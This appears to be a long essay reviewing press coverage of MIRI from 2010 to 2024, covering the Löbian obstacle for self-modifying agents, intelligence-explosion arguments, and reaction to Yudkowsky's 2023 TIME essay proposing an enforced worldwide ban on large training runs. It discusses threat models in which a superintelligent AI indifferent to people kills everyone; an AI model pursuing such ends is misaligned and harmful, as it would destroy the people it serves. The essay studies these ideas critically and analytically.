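Singularity University made matters worse. Kurzweil co-founded it, Google and NASA put money into it, and its campus was on a NASA site near San Jose. It was separate from the institute and had a much more optimistic outlook.

In June 2010 the New York Times ran a long feature by Ashlee Vance about Singularity University and the people around it, "In the Singularity Movement, Humans Are So Yesterday". In a passage that the Buddhist magazine Tricycle quoted, Vance describes the singularity as Kurzweil does, as a merger of people and machines that will do away with illness, old age and death. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Is "The Singularity" The Elite Geeks' Version Of "The Rapture"?* responded within a day and used the same definition. One LessWrong reader complained that Vance gave Kurzweil far too much emphasis.

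The mathematician Cathy O'Neil nevertheless read it as an article about the institute. In *Singularity Institute and Google*, a post on her blog, O'Neil (2013) wrote that it covered "the Singularity Institute's opening" and cited it as evidence of a close relationship between the institute and Google's founders. Google had just hired Kurzweil, and she asked what would happen if people who believed in the singularity also controlled a powerful company, and what they were planning for everybody else.

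Her question about Google was reasonable, but her main evidence concerned the wrong organisation. She also had some evidence about the right one. Norvig had spoken at the Summit three months earlier, and she quoted an essay in which Muehlhauser urged readers to donate to a group like his and said that a banker who gives money away can do more good than a charity worker or a researcher. She found the remark about bankers elitist, and that criticism does not depend on which organisation Google was funding.

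A commenter named Patrick, who knew some of the people involved, replied that Kurzweil, Muehlhauser and Vinge would each refuse to endorse the others' words in O'Neil's post. Kurzweil thought the singularity inevitable and benign, Muehlhauser thought it probable and possibly disastrous, and Vinge thought it too unpredictable to be worth trying to steer. Patrick granted that these distinctions must seem trivial to an outsider. He also mentioned that the institute was changing its name. It had made the change the day before her post, partly to prevent this confusion.

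### The Observer's cover story

In July 2012, three months before the last Summit, the New York Observer, a weekly newspaper, put the institute's supporters on its cover. Nitasha Tiku's "Faith, Hope, and Singularity: Entering the Matrix with New York's Futurist Set" covered LessWrong and its New York group as much as the institute. Tiku wrote that the site was fixated on a kind of futurism better suited to a cinema than a graduate seminar. She also wrote that because its members called themselves rationalists, it was "a lot harder to dismiss them as a 'doomsday cult'". She portrayed Yudkowsky as a messianic figure and gave his IQ, though he had told Wired News in 2001 that he did not want to rely on that sort of credential.

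Much of the article covered the private lives of Yudkowsky and people in the New York group, and LessWrong users argued mostly about this. The member who started the discussion said the article did not match the groups he knew in Toronto and Waterloo. Others addressed him as Malo, and one was fairly sure he worked for the institute, which would make him Malo Bourgon, now its chief executive.

Soon a notice appeared under Malo's post. It called the article tabloid reporting and said the link had been removed because the site's policy was "not to reward trolling" with publicity or a better place in Google's results. It said he could restore the link but politely asked him not to. Commenters took the removal to be Yudkowsky's decision, and several objected. One had already looked up the article after a newcomer mentioned joining the site because of it, and had posted the link in another thread.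 Malo restored the link with a tag that tells search engines not to count it.

The most serious complaint came from a commenter in the group Tiku wrote about, who said she had come to a private party and talked to people without telling them she was a reporter. If so, the guests had a real grievance, since they had no chance to decide what they wanted to see in print. But the same commenter said that the hosts had announced the party on a "semi-public list", and did not say whether anybody had asked her what she did.

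Other readers were pleased. One thought the article was very nice and took the group seriously, and was told that anyone who believed this was "somewhat socially tone-deaf". Another argued that a writer of light features had shown them unusual respect by getting almost nothing wrong. A reader who knew the groups in London and Edinburgh said the piece did not describe those at all, but was about what he would expect from a tabloid summary of Berkeley. He added that Tiku could have written something far more damning from the same material. One reader wrote, "We scored 'risque' instead of 'nutjob'," and counted this as a victory.

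Some readers were more troubled by Yudkowsky than by Tiku. One argued that Yudkowsky was the public face of a charity, and that people put off by his public comments about his private life might ignore LessWrong or decide not to donate to the institute. Others admired his openness and thought that a man with something to hide would have kept quiet.

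## Harper's at the Berkeley office and the coverage of the mathematics, 2013 to 2022

After 2012, journalists no longer had a Summit to attend. The institute mainly produced papers on agent foundations, and a reporter who visited its Berkeley office saw a few people and many whiteboards.

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) explains that the papers were needed because a superintelligence could develop its own tools and strategies for controlling its surroundings, so its makers would have to be careful. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) surveyed the problems the institute's researchers had found. Traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, so the agent never has to reason about itself. But a real machine is part of the world it acts on, and one that can improve itself has to reason about the machine it will become.

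### An agent that has to trust its successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an AI could approve a successor by proving it safe. Other mathematicians helped refine the work at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. The announcement of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* described it as a draft of about 20,000 words for mathematicians or "the highly mathematically literate". The agents "tile" because each builds a near copy of itself, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

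*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a shorter version. The agent in the paper has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever component that isn't fully trusted can suggest another action, but it must attach a formal proof that its suggestion is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof mechanically and follows the suggestion only if the proof is valid. As long as the agent's rules of proof lead only to true conclusions, the agent never does worse than its default, however deceptive the component is.

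Now suppose someone suggests replacing the agent with a successor that has the same design and the same rules of proof. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, since the successor is supposed to be cleverer. But a general argument seems to work. The successor will either take its own default, which the agent has already found acceptable, or do something it has proved to be at least as good. If it has proved this, it is true, so the successor is safe to build.

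Most people would accept that argument. The agent has to prove every step, and it gets stuck at "if the agent has proved this, it is true". That is a claim about the agent's own rules of proof. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a set of rules can prove such a claim about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.

Löb's theorem applies to any rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For any claim P, if the rules can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", they can also prove P. This is odd because the first statement asserts only that the rules are reliable about P, not that P is true. The proof uses a sentence L, which is "If L has a proof, then P is true." Logicians have a standard way of constructing sentences that refer to themselves like this.

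1. Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the rules can also prove that L has one.
2. L and "L has a proof" together give P. So if L has a proof, P has a proof.
3. By assumption, the rules can prove that if P has a proof, P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is L itself. The rules have therefore proved L.
5. So L has a proof, and by step 3, P is true.

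These steps work for any P, even "0 = 1". An agent that could prove that its own proofs were reliable for every P could therefore prove every P, and its proofs would be worthless. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, it could prove that every action is at least as good as its successor's default, which would make the default the worst choice.

If an agent can't prove that its own proofs are reliable, it also can't prove this about a successor with the same rules, even an exact copy of itself, so it can't approve the successor on that basis. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

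The danger of too much trust is easier to see in an example from the same paper that needs no symbols. An agent wants a button to get pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now or do nothing, in which case it will face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent decides it can wait. Every later self reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that cannot vouch for its later self can't make this argument, so it presses the button at once.

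One repair is to use rules of different strengths. Ordinary set theory is level 0, and each higher level adds an assurance that the proofs of the level below are true. An agent at level 7 can approve a successor at level 6, but after seven rewrites it reaches level 0 and has to stop. Starting at a higher level only postpones this, and each successor can prove less than its parent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises the obstacle as a chain of agents with ever weaker theories. Fallenstein found an arrangement in which the levels go up instead of down, so the rewrites never have to stop. But it works only for restricted claims, roughly those saying that some checkable condition holds at every moment, such as that the AI has not yet destroyed the world.

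The mathematician Nik Weaver took up the same problem in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). One of his suggestions was to let the successor think but not act, so that it only helps the first agent find proofs. For a machine that rewrites its own program, this could mean putting part of the program off limits.

Fallenstein and Soares admitted that formal logic was not a realistic way for an AI to reason about the physical world, but they thought it was a natural way to reason about a program's source code. They also expected similar problems in systems that don't rely on proofs, and one early design that replaced proofs with probabilities did fall into the procrastination paradox. A critic on LessWrong thought MIRI had oversold its work on probabilities, and objected that people seem able to predict their own behaviour despite Löb's theorem.

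The critic had a point. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He did not show that such agents would approve their successors, and the paper sketches the first basic results of that kind. But *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found the same contradiction in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on. A reporter in 2013 could fairly have called this a real problem in logic whose connection to any AI that people would build was uncertain.

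### Eight minutes of mathematics

*Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Frank, 2015) describes a visit to the office in July 2013, three months after the second workshop. Harper's published the article in January 2015 with the subtitle "Among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley". It is about 8,500 words long, and most of it covers other people. It opens and closes with Ethereum, a system then under development for running contracts without a middleman. In between, the police arrest Frank on an Occupy Wall Street march, he reads Peter Thiel's lectures, and he attends a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality. Vassar, who had left the institute more than a year before Frank met him, gets more space than anyone who still worked there.

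At the office, young men sprawled on beanbags among whiteboards "half black with equations". Frank wore a T-shirt summarizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a souvenir of the number-theory camp he attended at fifteen. Yudkowsky asked whether the shirt was an accurate guide to Frank's abilities and whether he should "start blabbing math at you". Frank writes that eight minutes of probability and game theory followed. He describes Yudkowsky's face instead of the mathematics, and says it kept grimacing as if Yudkowsky did not quite control it.

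Yudkowsky had complained in 2001 that Wired News had included no technical ideas. This time he spent eight minutes explaining some to a reporter who had been to mathematics camp, and none got into print. Frank's label suggests that he heard about something other than, or in addition to, the Löbian obstacle. He may not have followed the explanation, or he may have followed it and decided that his readers wouldn't. Either would be understandable in a general magazine. But a paragraph about the button would have been a better story than the T-shirt, and it would have told readers what the people on the beanbags did all day.

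At the workshop, Frank also talked to somebody who could have told it to him, a German called Benja, whom he had noticed at MIRI the day before and who was almost certainly Benja Fallenstein. Frank describes Benja's height, posture, ponytail, socks with sandals, and wish to sign up ageing parents for cryonics, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. He adds that Benja had come to the workshop to stop procrastinating. He also reports that Benja gave humanity only about a 30 per cent chance of getting through another century without an intelligence explosion, while part of Benja's brain still called this "crazy talk". That detail is good because it shows somebody who had been persuaded despite finding the idea as strange as an outsider would. Frank does not mention any theorems, and the paper on the procrastination paradox came out the following year.

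Yudkowsky told Frank that the institute's long-term aim was to solve all the problems of a stable, self-improving and benevolent AI and then "to build one". This matches the mission on the institute's tax forms at the time, and Frank was right to print it.

Frank's account of the argument is fair. He covers the intelligence explosion and the paperclip maker, which he credits to Bostrom, and says that Yudkowsky therefore wants an AI that shares human values. Only his description of the proposed rescuers as a "heroic team of rationalists" is jarring, because it sounds more like his wording than theirs.

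Frank then tells readers that AI researchers had no consensus that an intelligence explosion was possible, or that such a team would be the best defence against one. This was accurate, and more careful than saying that experts rejected the idea. But he does not name a researcher on either side or give any of their reasons. The only outsider in the article who works on AI is Frank's roommate at the workshop, a Google scientist who worked on neural networks. He called the participants the nicest people you could meet, and then wondered whether effective, rational people would be there at all. His remarks about the participants don't help a reader decide whether a machine could improve itself.

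Frank credits the institute's support, including a year's revenue of more than $1 million, to Yudkowsky's "rhetorical ability as much as to any technical skill". He had some evidence about the rhetoric, since a quarter of the 1,636 people who answered a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long work of fan fiction. Frank hated the little he had managed to read before the visit, though he later swiped through thousands of pages on his Kindle. He left out the mathematics, so his article gives readers no way to judge the technical skill.

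Frank discusses only one technical proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He doubts that even one person's wishes would fit together, let alone everyone's. The objection is serious, but the proposal was nine years old when he visited, and the work on the whiteboards was probably about something else.

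Near the end, Frank writes that Thiel, Vassar and Yudkowsky all take it on faith that corporate capitalism, left alone a little longer, will bring an age of abundance. This is plainly wrong about Yudkowsky. A few pages earlier, Frank had explained that Yudkowsky expected an AI without the right values to kill everyone, and somebody who believes that does not think companies need only be left alone. Frank seems to have wanted a single worldview for Silicon Valley, and to have included Yudkowsky because he was close to that world.

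Yudkowsky made this kind of portrait hard to avoid. As they stood up to leave the room, he suggested that Frank turn the recorder back on, then told him, "This is the New Enlightenment." A reporter who is asked to record a line like that will probably print it. In 2001, however, Yudkowsky had said he would rather become faceless than distract people from the work.

### "I didn't write the headlines"

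LessWrong users discussed the article at length, and Frank joined in. He said he had not written the headlines, which included the cover line "Power and paranoia in Silicon Valley", but accepted that readers would judge his intentions by them. He also said that much of his material was cut in editing, including a visit to a technology conference meant to show ordinary start-up culture. He did not consider MIRI and its neighbours typical of Silicon Valley at all. If so, the cut did real damage, because readers of the published article have nothing more normal to compare them with. Frank said he had needed months of exposure before things that had seemed weird seemed more normal.

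Frank had called the workshop "overhygienic". A reader objected indignantly that encouraging hand sanitizer was only sensible when forty people were sharing food for four days. Frank explained that he had meant the participants' habits of thought.

Commenters disagreed more seriously about the article's descriptions of bodies and clothes. One feared that a Harper's reader who came across the subject again would remember only something about a man who couldn't control his face, have a laugh and move on. He argued that such details stick, while the arguments had got only a few sentences, each with a short rebuttal. Another pointed out that Alan Turing had a stammer, yellow teeth and dirty fingernails, which an unsympathetic visitor could have made much of. Others were content with the article. One praised it as "good sociology" that was sardonic without sneering, and another thought the amount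 of mockery was about right. A third suggested reading it as a travelogue, in which the writer records what a strange country felt like without trying to assess its institutions.

The article is best read as a travelogue. Frank describes nearly everyone in this way, including himself. He mentions the jug ears, acne and peeling shoe of Buterin, whom he plainly likes. So the complaint that he singled out MIRI's people for ridicule is weak. The complaint that Harper's described a mathematician's face but not the mathematics is stronger, because a magazine can describe both.

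Commenters also argued about the word "libertarians". One thought that emphasising the community's many liberals and socialists would not have helped. He reasoned that the magazine's readers saw liberalism as normal and libertarianism as odd, so any noticeable number of libertarians would have ended up in the title. As evidence, he observed that no journalist had yet remarked on the near absence of ordinary conservatives, who made up about half of the United States. Another reader noticed that Frank had reported the survey as 88.8 per cent men and 78.7 per cent straight, and said that giving the percentages of women and of people who were not straight would have left a very different impression.

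They disagreed about whether any of this mattered. One view was that the article was a mild setback, because MIRI needed to win over computer scientists and it gave them something silly to talk about instead. The reply was that computer scientists were not Harper's readers, and that appearing strange was fine if you also appeared influential.

### The respectable version

Between Frank's visit and his article, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a bestseller and was recommended by Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Bostrom was a professor at Oxford and directed its Future of Humanity Institute, so an editor could now assign an article about the danger of AI without sending a reporter to Berkeley.

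At first MIRI shared in the attention. In October 2014 the Financial Times, which had put Bostrom's book at the top of its summer science reading list, ran a story by Richard Waters that MIRI described as being about "MIRI and others" and recommended on its website. In July 2016 the newspaper published a long profile of Bostrom, *Artificial intelligence* (Thornhill 2016), which mentions neither MIRI nor Yudkowsky. It reports Bostrom's belief that the problem of controlling a superintelligence may be solvable if people start early enough and apply enough mathematical talent. MIRI had been trying to do this for years, but readers of the profile would not have learned that anyone outside Oxford had begun.

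In November 2015 the New Yorker published a much longer portrait of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), which gives the institute one sentence in its history of the idea. Khatchadourian writes that in 2005 an organisation called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began to operate out of Silicon Valley, and that its main founder published "a stream of literature on the dangers of A.I." He does not name the founder there, and the institute had changed its name almost three years before the article appeared. What the sentence says is correct, but it makes the institute sound like a publisher of warnings.

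Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom had been an active member of the Extropians' discussion group. But Bostrom told the New Yorker that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed away for fear of being confused with "flaky, crackpot" types. Khatchadourian makes a similar distinction when he writes that by 2015 the people raising the alarm were no longer just former Extropians but "credentialled". Yudkowsky was a former Extropian with no credentials, so he did not fit well in an article about how the subject had become respectable, whatever he had contributed to it.

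Khatchadourian covers AI researchers' views far better than Frank does. He describes a 2009 meeting at Asilomar, in California, where a panel of researchers was mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion, and a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico that ended with many prominent researchers signing a call for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". He quotes Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who thought AI was "eons away", and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who knew of no proof that Bostrom's problems weren't real. The article shows that the experts disagreed mainly about how soon superintelligent machines might arrive and whether it made sense to prepare.

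Khatchadourian also came very close to discussing MIRI's mathematics. Among the open questions from the Asilomar meeting, he lists whether software can fundamentally rewrite itself "without risking crippling breakdowns", and he answers that no one knows. The Löbian obstacle is one precise form of that question, and Fallenstein and Soares had already published on it. At the Oxford institute, he asked a philosopher working at a whiteboard covered in notation what he was doing. The man said it was a problem to do with an aspect of AI called planning, and looked irritated. "I left him alone," Khatchadourian writes. Harper's readers had learned about as much from Yudkowsky's whiteboards, although Frank had sat through the explanation.

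A plain account of the problem eventually appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the same risks as MIRI, rather than in a newspaper or magazine. Creighton (2019) interviewed Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. She describes a parent agent that must confirm that a child agent's reasoning is good before creating it, although the child reasons much as the parent does. She mentions Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is the special case of Löb's theorem in which the proposition is a contradiction.

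Kumar's team had tried to build a working toy version of one partial solution, in which the agent proves an action safe for some number of further steps without being told the number. This turned out to be a massive undertaking. They built much of what such a proof would need and came to understand better what was missing. Kumar thought that MIRI's later work on "logical inductors" might offer another solution.

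Creighton overstates the problem when she writes that an AI cannot use its own reasoning to determine whether its reasoning is good. The theorems rule out a blanket proof that its reasoning is good, but the AI can still check any particular proof or accept high confidence instead of proof. Still, she explained the problem in only about a thousand words, without symbols, while Harper's had more than eight times as much space.

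### Horgan's questions

In his interview with Yudkowsky for Scientific American's blog network, John Horgan does not ask him to explain what MIRI's researchers are working on. He asks about films, college, religion, immortality, utopia and whether superintelligences will have anything like sexual desire. Horgan begins by saying that he is perpetually astonished by smart people who believe preposterous things, and his examples are Yudkowsky and Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, who believes in the resurrection of Jesus. He also calls Yudkowsky "a stubbornly original theorist" and says that the arrogance in his writing is part of its charm.

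The work still comes up in Yudkowsky's answer about sexual desire. He says that somebody could build a machine with such a desire after solving, among other things, the general problem of "building AIs that stably want particular things as they self-improve". That phrase is a good summary of the purpose of the work on successors. Horgan then asks whether superintelligent beings would be nonviolent. Yudkowsky describes MIRI's own role in one sentence near the end of another answer, saying that its mission is to do the research that people in thirty years will desperately wish had begun thirty years earlier.

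Horgan drew out the argument for an intelligence explosion by asking Yudkowsky why it was wrong to call the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, as Horgan had done. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. He then explained what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an AI improves itself, and this makes it clever enough to find another improvement *k* times as large. If *k* stays at one half, the improvements shrink, and their total never exceeds twice the first. If *k* stays at one and a half, the tenth further improvement is about 58 times as large as the first. Whether a real machine's intelligence would explode or level off depends on the value of *k* and how long it holds, not on anyone's motives for believing in the singularity.

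Yudkowsky had some evidence that the first steps would be large. Chess programs had passed the human level without diminishing returns on better hardware and software, and human brains are not vastly bigger than chimpanzee brains. None of this measures *k* for a machine that redesigns itself, and Yudkowsky said that the debate was not simple. He also accepted, though he thought it improbable, that there might be no explosion, in which case MIRI's work would come to nothing and the money could have bought mosquito nets instead. Harper's had reported that experts disagreed, and the New Yorker had reported who they were. This interview gave readers a way to think about which of them might be right, although it presented only one side and Horgan did not challenge it.

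Horgan also asked Yudkowsky what he would do as king of the world. After a long list of economic reforms, Yudkowsky turned to AI and proposed a research project on an island, with pay matching the top hedge funds, where people could work on the problem without publishing anything that brought the danger closer. He doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long, now that computers were everywhere.

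## The 2023 TIME essay and the turn to public campaigning

Yudkowsky had told Horgan he doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long. On 29 March 2023 he nevertheless called for one in a TIME magazine essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He was replying to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had published that day. The letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than none, but he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

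Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, that TIME gave him one day to write the essay so that it would be topical. In the TIME essay, he wrote that if anybody built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. AI research had taken more than sixty years to get as far as it had, and he thought making a superintelligence safe could easily take half as long. He also argued that researchers would have to succeed on the first serious attempt, since a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

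He wrote little about why such a machine would be hostile or indifferent, so readers new to the subject had to take this central claim on trust. He mostly offered comparisons, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a leading chess program, and the remark that an AI which doesn't care about people can still use their atoms.

### What he asked governments to do

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, the long computations that produce a model, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do this computing, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He was open to exempting AIs trained only to solve problems in biology, but would drop the exemption at once if it complicated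 matters.

On enforcement, he wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that the allied nuclear powers would accept some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

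### Laughter at the White House

The essay came up at the White House press briefing the next day. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about the open letter, then turned to Yudkowsky. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he cited "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this did not sound good. She and others in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She answered that there was a comprehensive process in place.

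Unusually for a journalist, Doocy named the institute and not Yudkowsky. He quoted Yudkowsky accurately, and his second question deserved a better answer than it got. He then asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. Yudkowsky had written that none of the danger depended on whether AIs were conscious. But he had also discussed at some length whether they might be, as a separate moral problem, and Doocy may have got the idea from that discussion.

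Doocy did not mention airstrikes. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* named Yudkowsky and quoted his forecast and his demand for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium, but it also left out how he wanted governments to enforce it. A Fox viewer would have found him alarming but would not have thought he favoured military action.

Other reports were less careful. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* and Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* for the Independent, both treated the exchange as comedy and wrongly dated it to Friday. When Jean-Pierre said that the White House had seen "the letter", Asher took her to mean a letter from MIRI, but she meant the one from the Future of Life Institute, which Yudkowsky had declined to sign. Asher did give MIRI its own paragraph, with its founding date, its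 move to Silicon Valley and two of its donors, Peter Thiel and Vitalik Buterin. He attributed its history to a fear of self-aware or superintelligent machines, and so left out the founders' original plan to build one.

Two months later the chief executives of the three leading AI labs signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When someone asked about it at the White House, "no one laughed", according to *AI #14*, a weekly roundup of AI news. The signatures were probably the main reason for the different reaction. The statement also proposed no government action, so reporters had nothing like the essay's airstrikes to write about.

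### "By any means necessary"

Some outlets concentrated on the airstrike passage, which Fox had skipped. Futurism, a technology news site, quoted the line correctly but wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary". That phrase was Futurism's own, and it was wrong because Yudkowsky had listed the specific measures he wanted.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* went further, reporting that he wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that would not stop their research. He had not written that, as readers could see from the passages Vice reprinted. Vice also misreported his proposed limit on computing power as a limit on "power draw", which means electricity use.

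Vice's objections were better than its summary. It argued that if China or the United States bombed a data centre in the other country, the two nuclear powers would go to war. It also pointed out that nuclear weapons already exist, while a superintelligence might never exist. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid such a war by having both countries join the agreement. But he did not explain how to get them to join, and if China stayed out and built a large cluster, his policy would have required the strike that Vice described.

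Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, published later in 2023, was the most serious attack. Its writer had defended longtermism, a philosophy that gives enormous weight to the far future, for about ten years before turning against it. The writer reported that Yudkowsky wanted a treaty and opposed nuclear first strikes, but asked why this mattered if the result was nuclear war anyway. The writer worried more about Yudkowsky's followers, arguing that people who believe a near-infinitely valuable future is at stake can persuade themselves that almost anything is permissible, including violence by "lone wolves".

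Truthdig based this on more than the essay. Three days after the essay appeared, someone asked Yudkowsky on social media how many people could be allowed to die to prevent human-level AI. He answered that there should be enough survivors for "a viable reproductive population", with room to spare. Truthdig's writer put that number at 40,000 and concluded that Yudkowsky would allow more than eight billion deaths. Yudkowsky was describing how many deaths would still be better than extinction, not proposing to kill anyone, but people who did not share his premise understandably found his answer monstrous.

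Another of his answers is harder to defend. Asked whether he would have supported bombing the virus laboratory in Wuhan in 2019, Yudkowsky said he thought it about 50% likely that the laboratory had killed a few million people. He said that if he could bomb it secretly, he probably would, "and then throw up a lot", but that doing it openly would not be worth the damage to his credibility on AI. The question was a time-travel hypothetical and had nothing to do with data centres, but he was describing a secret bombing by a private person, and he gave his reputation rather than the law as his reason for not doing it openly.

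The writer also quoted the minutes of a 2022 AI safety workshop in Berkeley, where somebody had suggested posting bombs to AI companies. The suggestion was followed by "lol", and the writer could not tell how serious it was. MIRI had not been directly involved in the workshop, though it later employed one of the organisers.

### Yudkowsky's answer, and the words he left out

Yudkowsky replied on Twitter on 30 March, arguing that every law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. He said he had stated openly what his treaty would require so that honest opponents could argue that it was too much. He wrote that calling this "violence" ignored the difference between lawful and unlawful force. On 31 March he added that he had not proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that governments should destroy the data centre with conventional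 weapons even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear ones.

Yudkowsky also wanted the essay on MIRI's blog because TIME had many advertisements and, in some countries, a paywall. The copies on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum included his clarifications, but the TIME version did not.

The essay supports Yudkowsky on the main point. He describes governments acting to protect an international ban, and he doesn't invite private individuals to attack anything or ask anyone to use nuclear weapons first. He later complained that opponents had invented a quotation in which he called for "bombing datacenters". His objection to the word "bombing" is weak, since an airstrike is a bombing. But the short version also leaves out the word "rogue", the ban and the governments, which makes him sound as if he were recommending terrorism.

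Yet the essay is harsher than his defence of it in two respects. "Enforcing a treaty" usually means acting against a country that signed it and then broke it, but Yudkowsky wrote about a country that had never joined. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that they knew of no treaty that allowed force against outsiders, except where an outsider had attacked a member first. Yudkowsky had offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. The reader replied that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it, but agreed that Israel had made the right decision. Yudkowsky had conceded that his policy would be extraordinary.

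When he explained on 31 March what he had meant about nuclear war, he also shortened his own sentence, using an ellipsis in place of the words that put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Vice's headline is therefore closer to what he wrote than the article's opening paragraphs are, provided the reader knows that he expects advanced AI to kill everyone and a nuclear war to leave survivors. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the page that lists his articles, also links the essay to nuclear war, as the picture beside it has the file name "AI-mushroom-cloud".

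One sympathetic LessWrong commenter disputed Yudkowsky's use of the word "violence", arguing that an airstrike is violent whoever orders it. The commenter, a German, distrusted the idea that legal killing is different from other killing. The commenter still respected Yudkowsky for not mincing words, reasoning that anyone who wants such a treaty to work has to accept force as a last resort.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer to the fear of lone attackers. He thought lawful force was morally different from private violence because it is predictable, and people can avoid it by obeying the law. He also argued that private violence could not work. If one company disappeared, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought, and if one researcher disappeared, somebody else would make a different advance a few months later. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI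 research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. He concluded that only a worldwide ban could help, and that only states could impose one.

This answers Truthdig fairly directly, because it gives even someone who cares only about consequences a reason not to attack anyone. But the practical half of the argument persuades only people who agree with him about how the industry would react, and Truthdig was worried about people who might judge the consequences for themselves.

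### The man on the list

Later in 2023, TIME included Yudkowsky in its list of influential people in AI. Its entry, *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), begins with a poorly lit selfie that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted in February, showing himself with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes. It describes Yudkowsky as one of the founders of AI alignment and as a decision theorist who did not attend high school or college, a detail that had appeared in press coverage of him since Wired News in 2001. Its account of his essay is fairer than most because it presents the airstrike as something governments could order under multinational agreements.

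TIME traces Yudkowsky's campaign to February 2023, when he appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, expecting to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void". People listened, so he made more appearances, including a TED talk and a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman.

The entry wrongly reports that MIRI changed its mission to "Death With Dignity" on 1 April 2022, and adds that this was no April Fools' joke. As evidence it cites MIRI's policy of not matching staff contributions to 401(k) retirement accounts, which a spokesperson had explained by saying that AI would be so disruptive, "for worse or for better", that traditional retirement planning was moot. MIRI had not adopted the strategy in the post, and the retirement policy does not show that it had. The spokesperson's explanation even allowed for the future turning out well.

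The entry says nothing else about the institute except its founding and change of name, and it mentions no research or other staff. Yudkowsky did not mention MIRI in the essay, and neither Vice nor Futurism named it. Many readers could therefore learn his views in detail without learning that he worked at MIRI.

Early in 2024 the Guardian ran a feature on neo-Luddites, people who resist new technology, and Yudkowsky was the most pessimistic person it interviewed. The label is understandable because he wanted to stop a technology, but it suggests an objection to machines in general. His essay had considered letting AI for biology continue, and MIRI still hoped that someone would one day build a superintelligence safely.

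### The institute decides to campaign

The reaction to the essay helped change what MIRI did. In January 2024, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon reported that the essay had been TIME's most visited page for a week. He also recalled that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had opened a Senate forum the previous autumn by asking participants for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, while senators and their staff took notes.

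MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. Bourgon thought such efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

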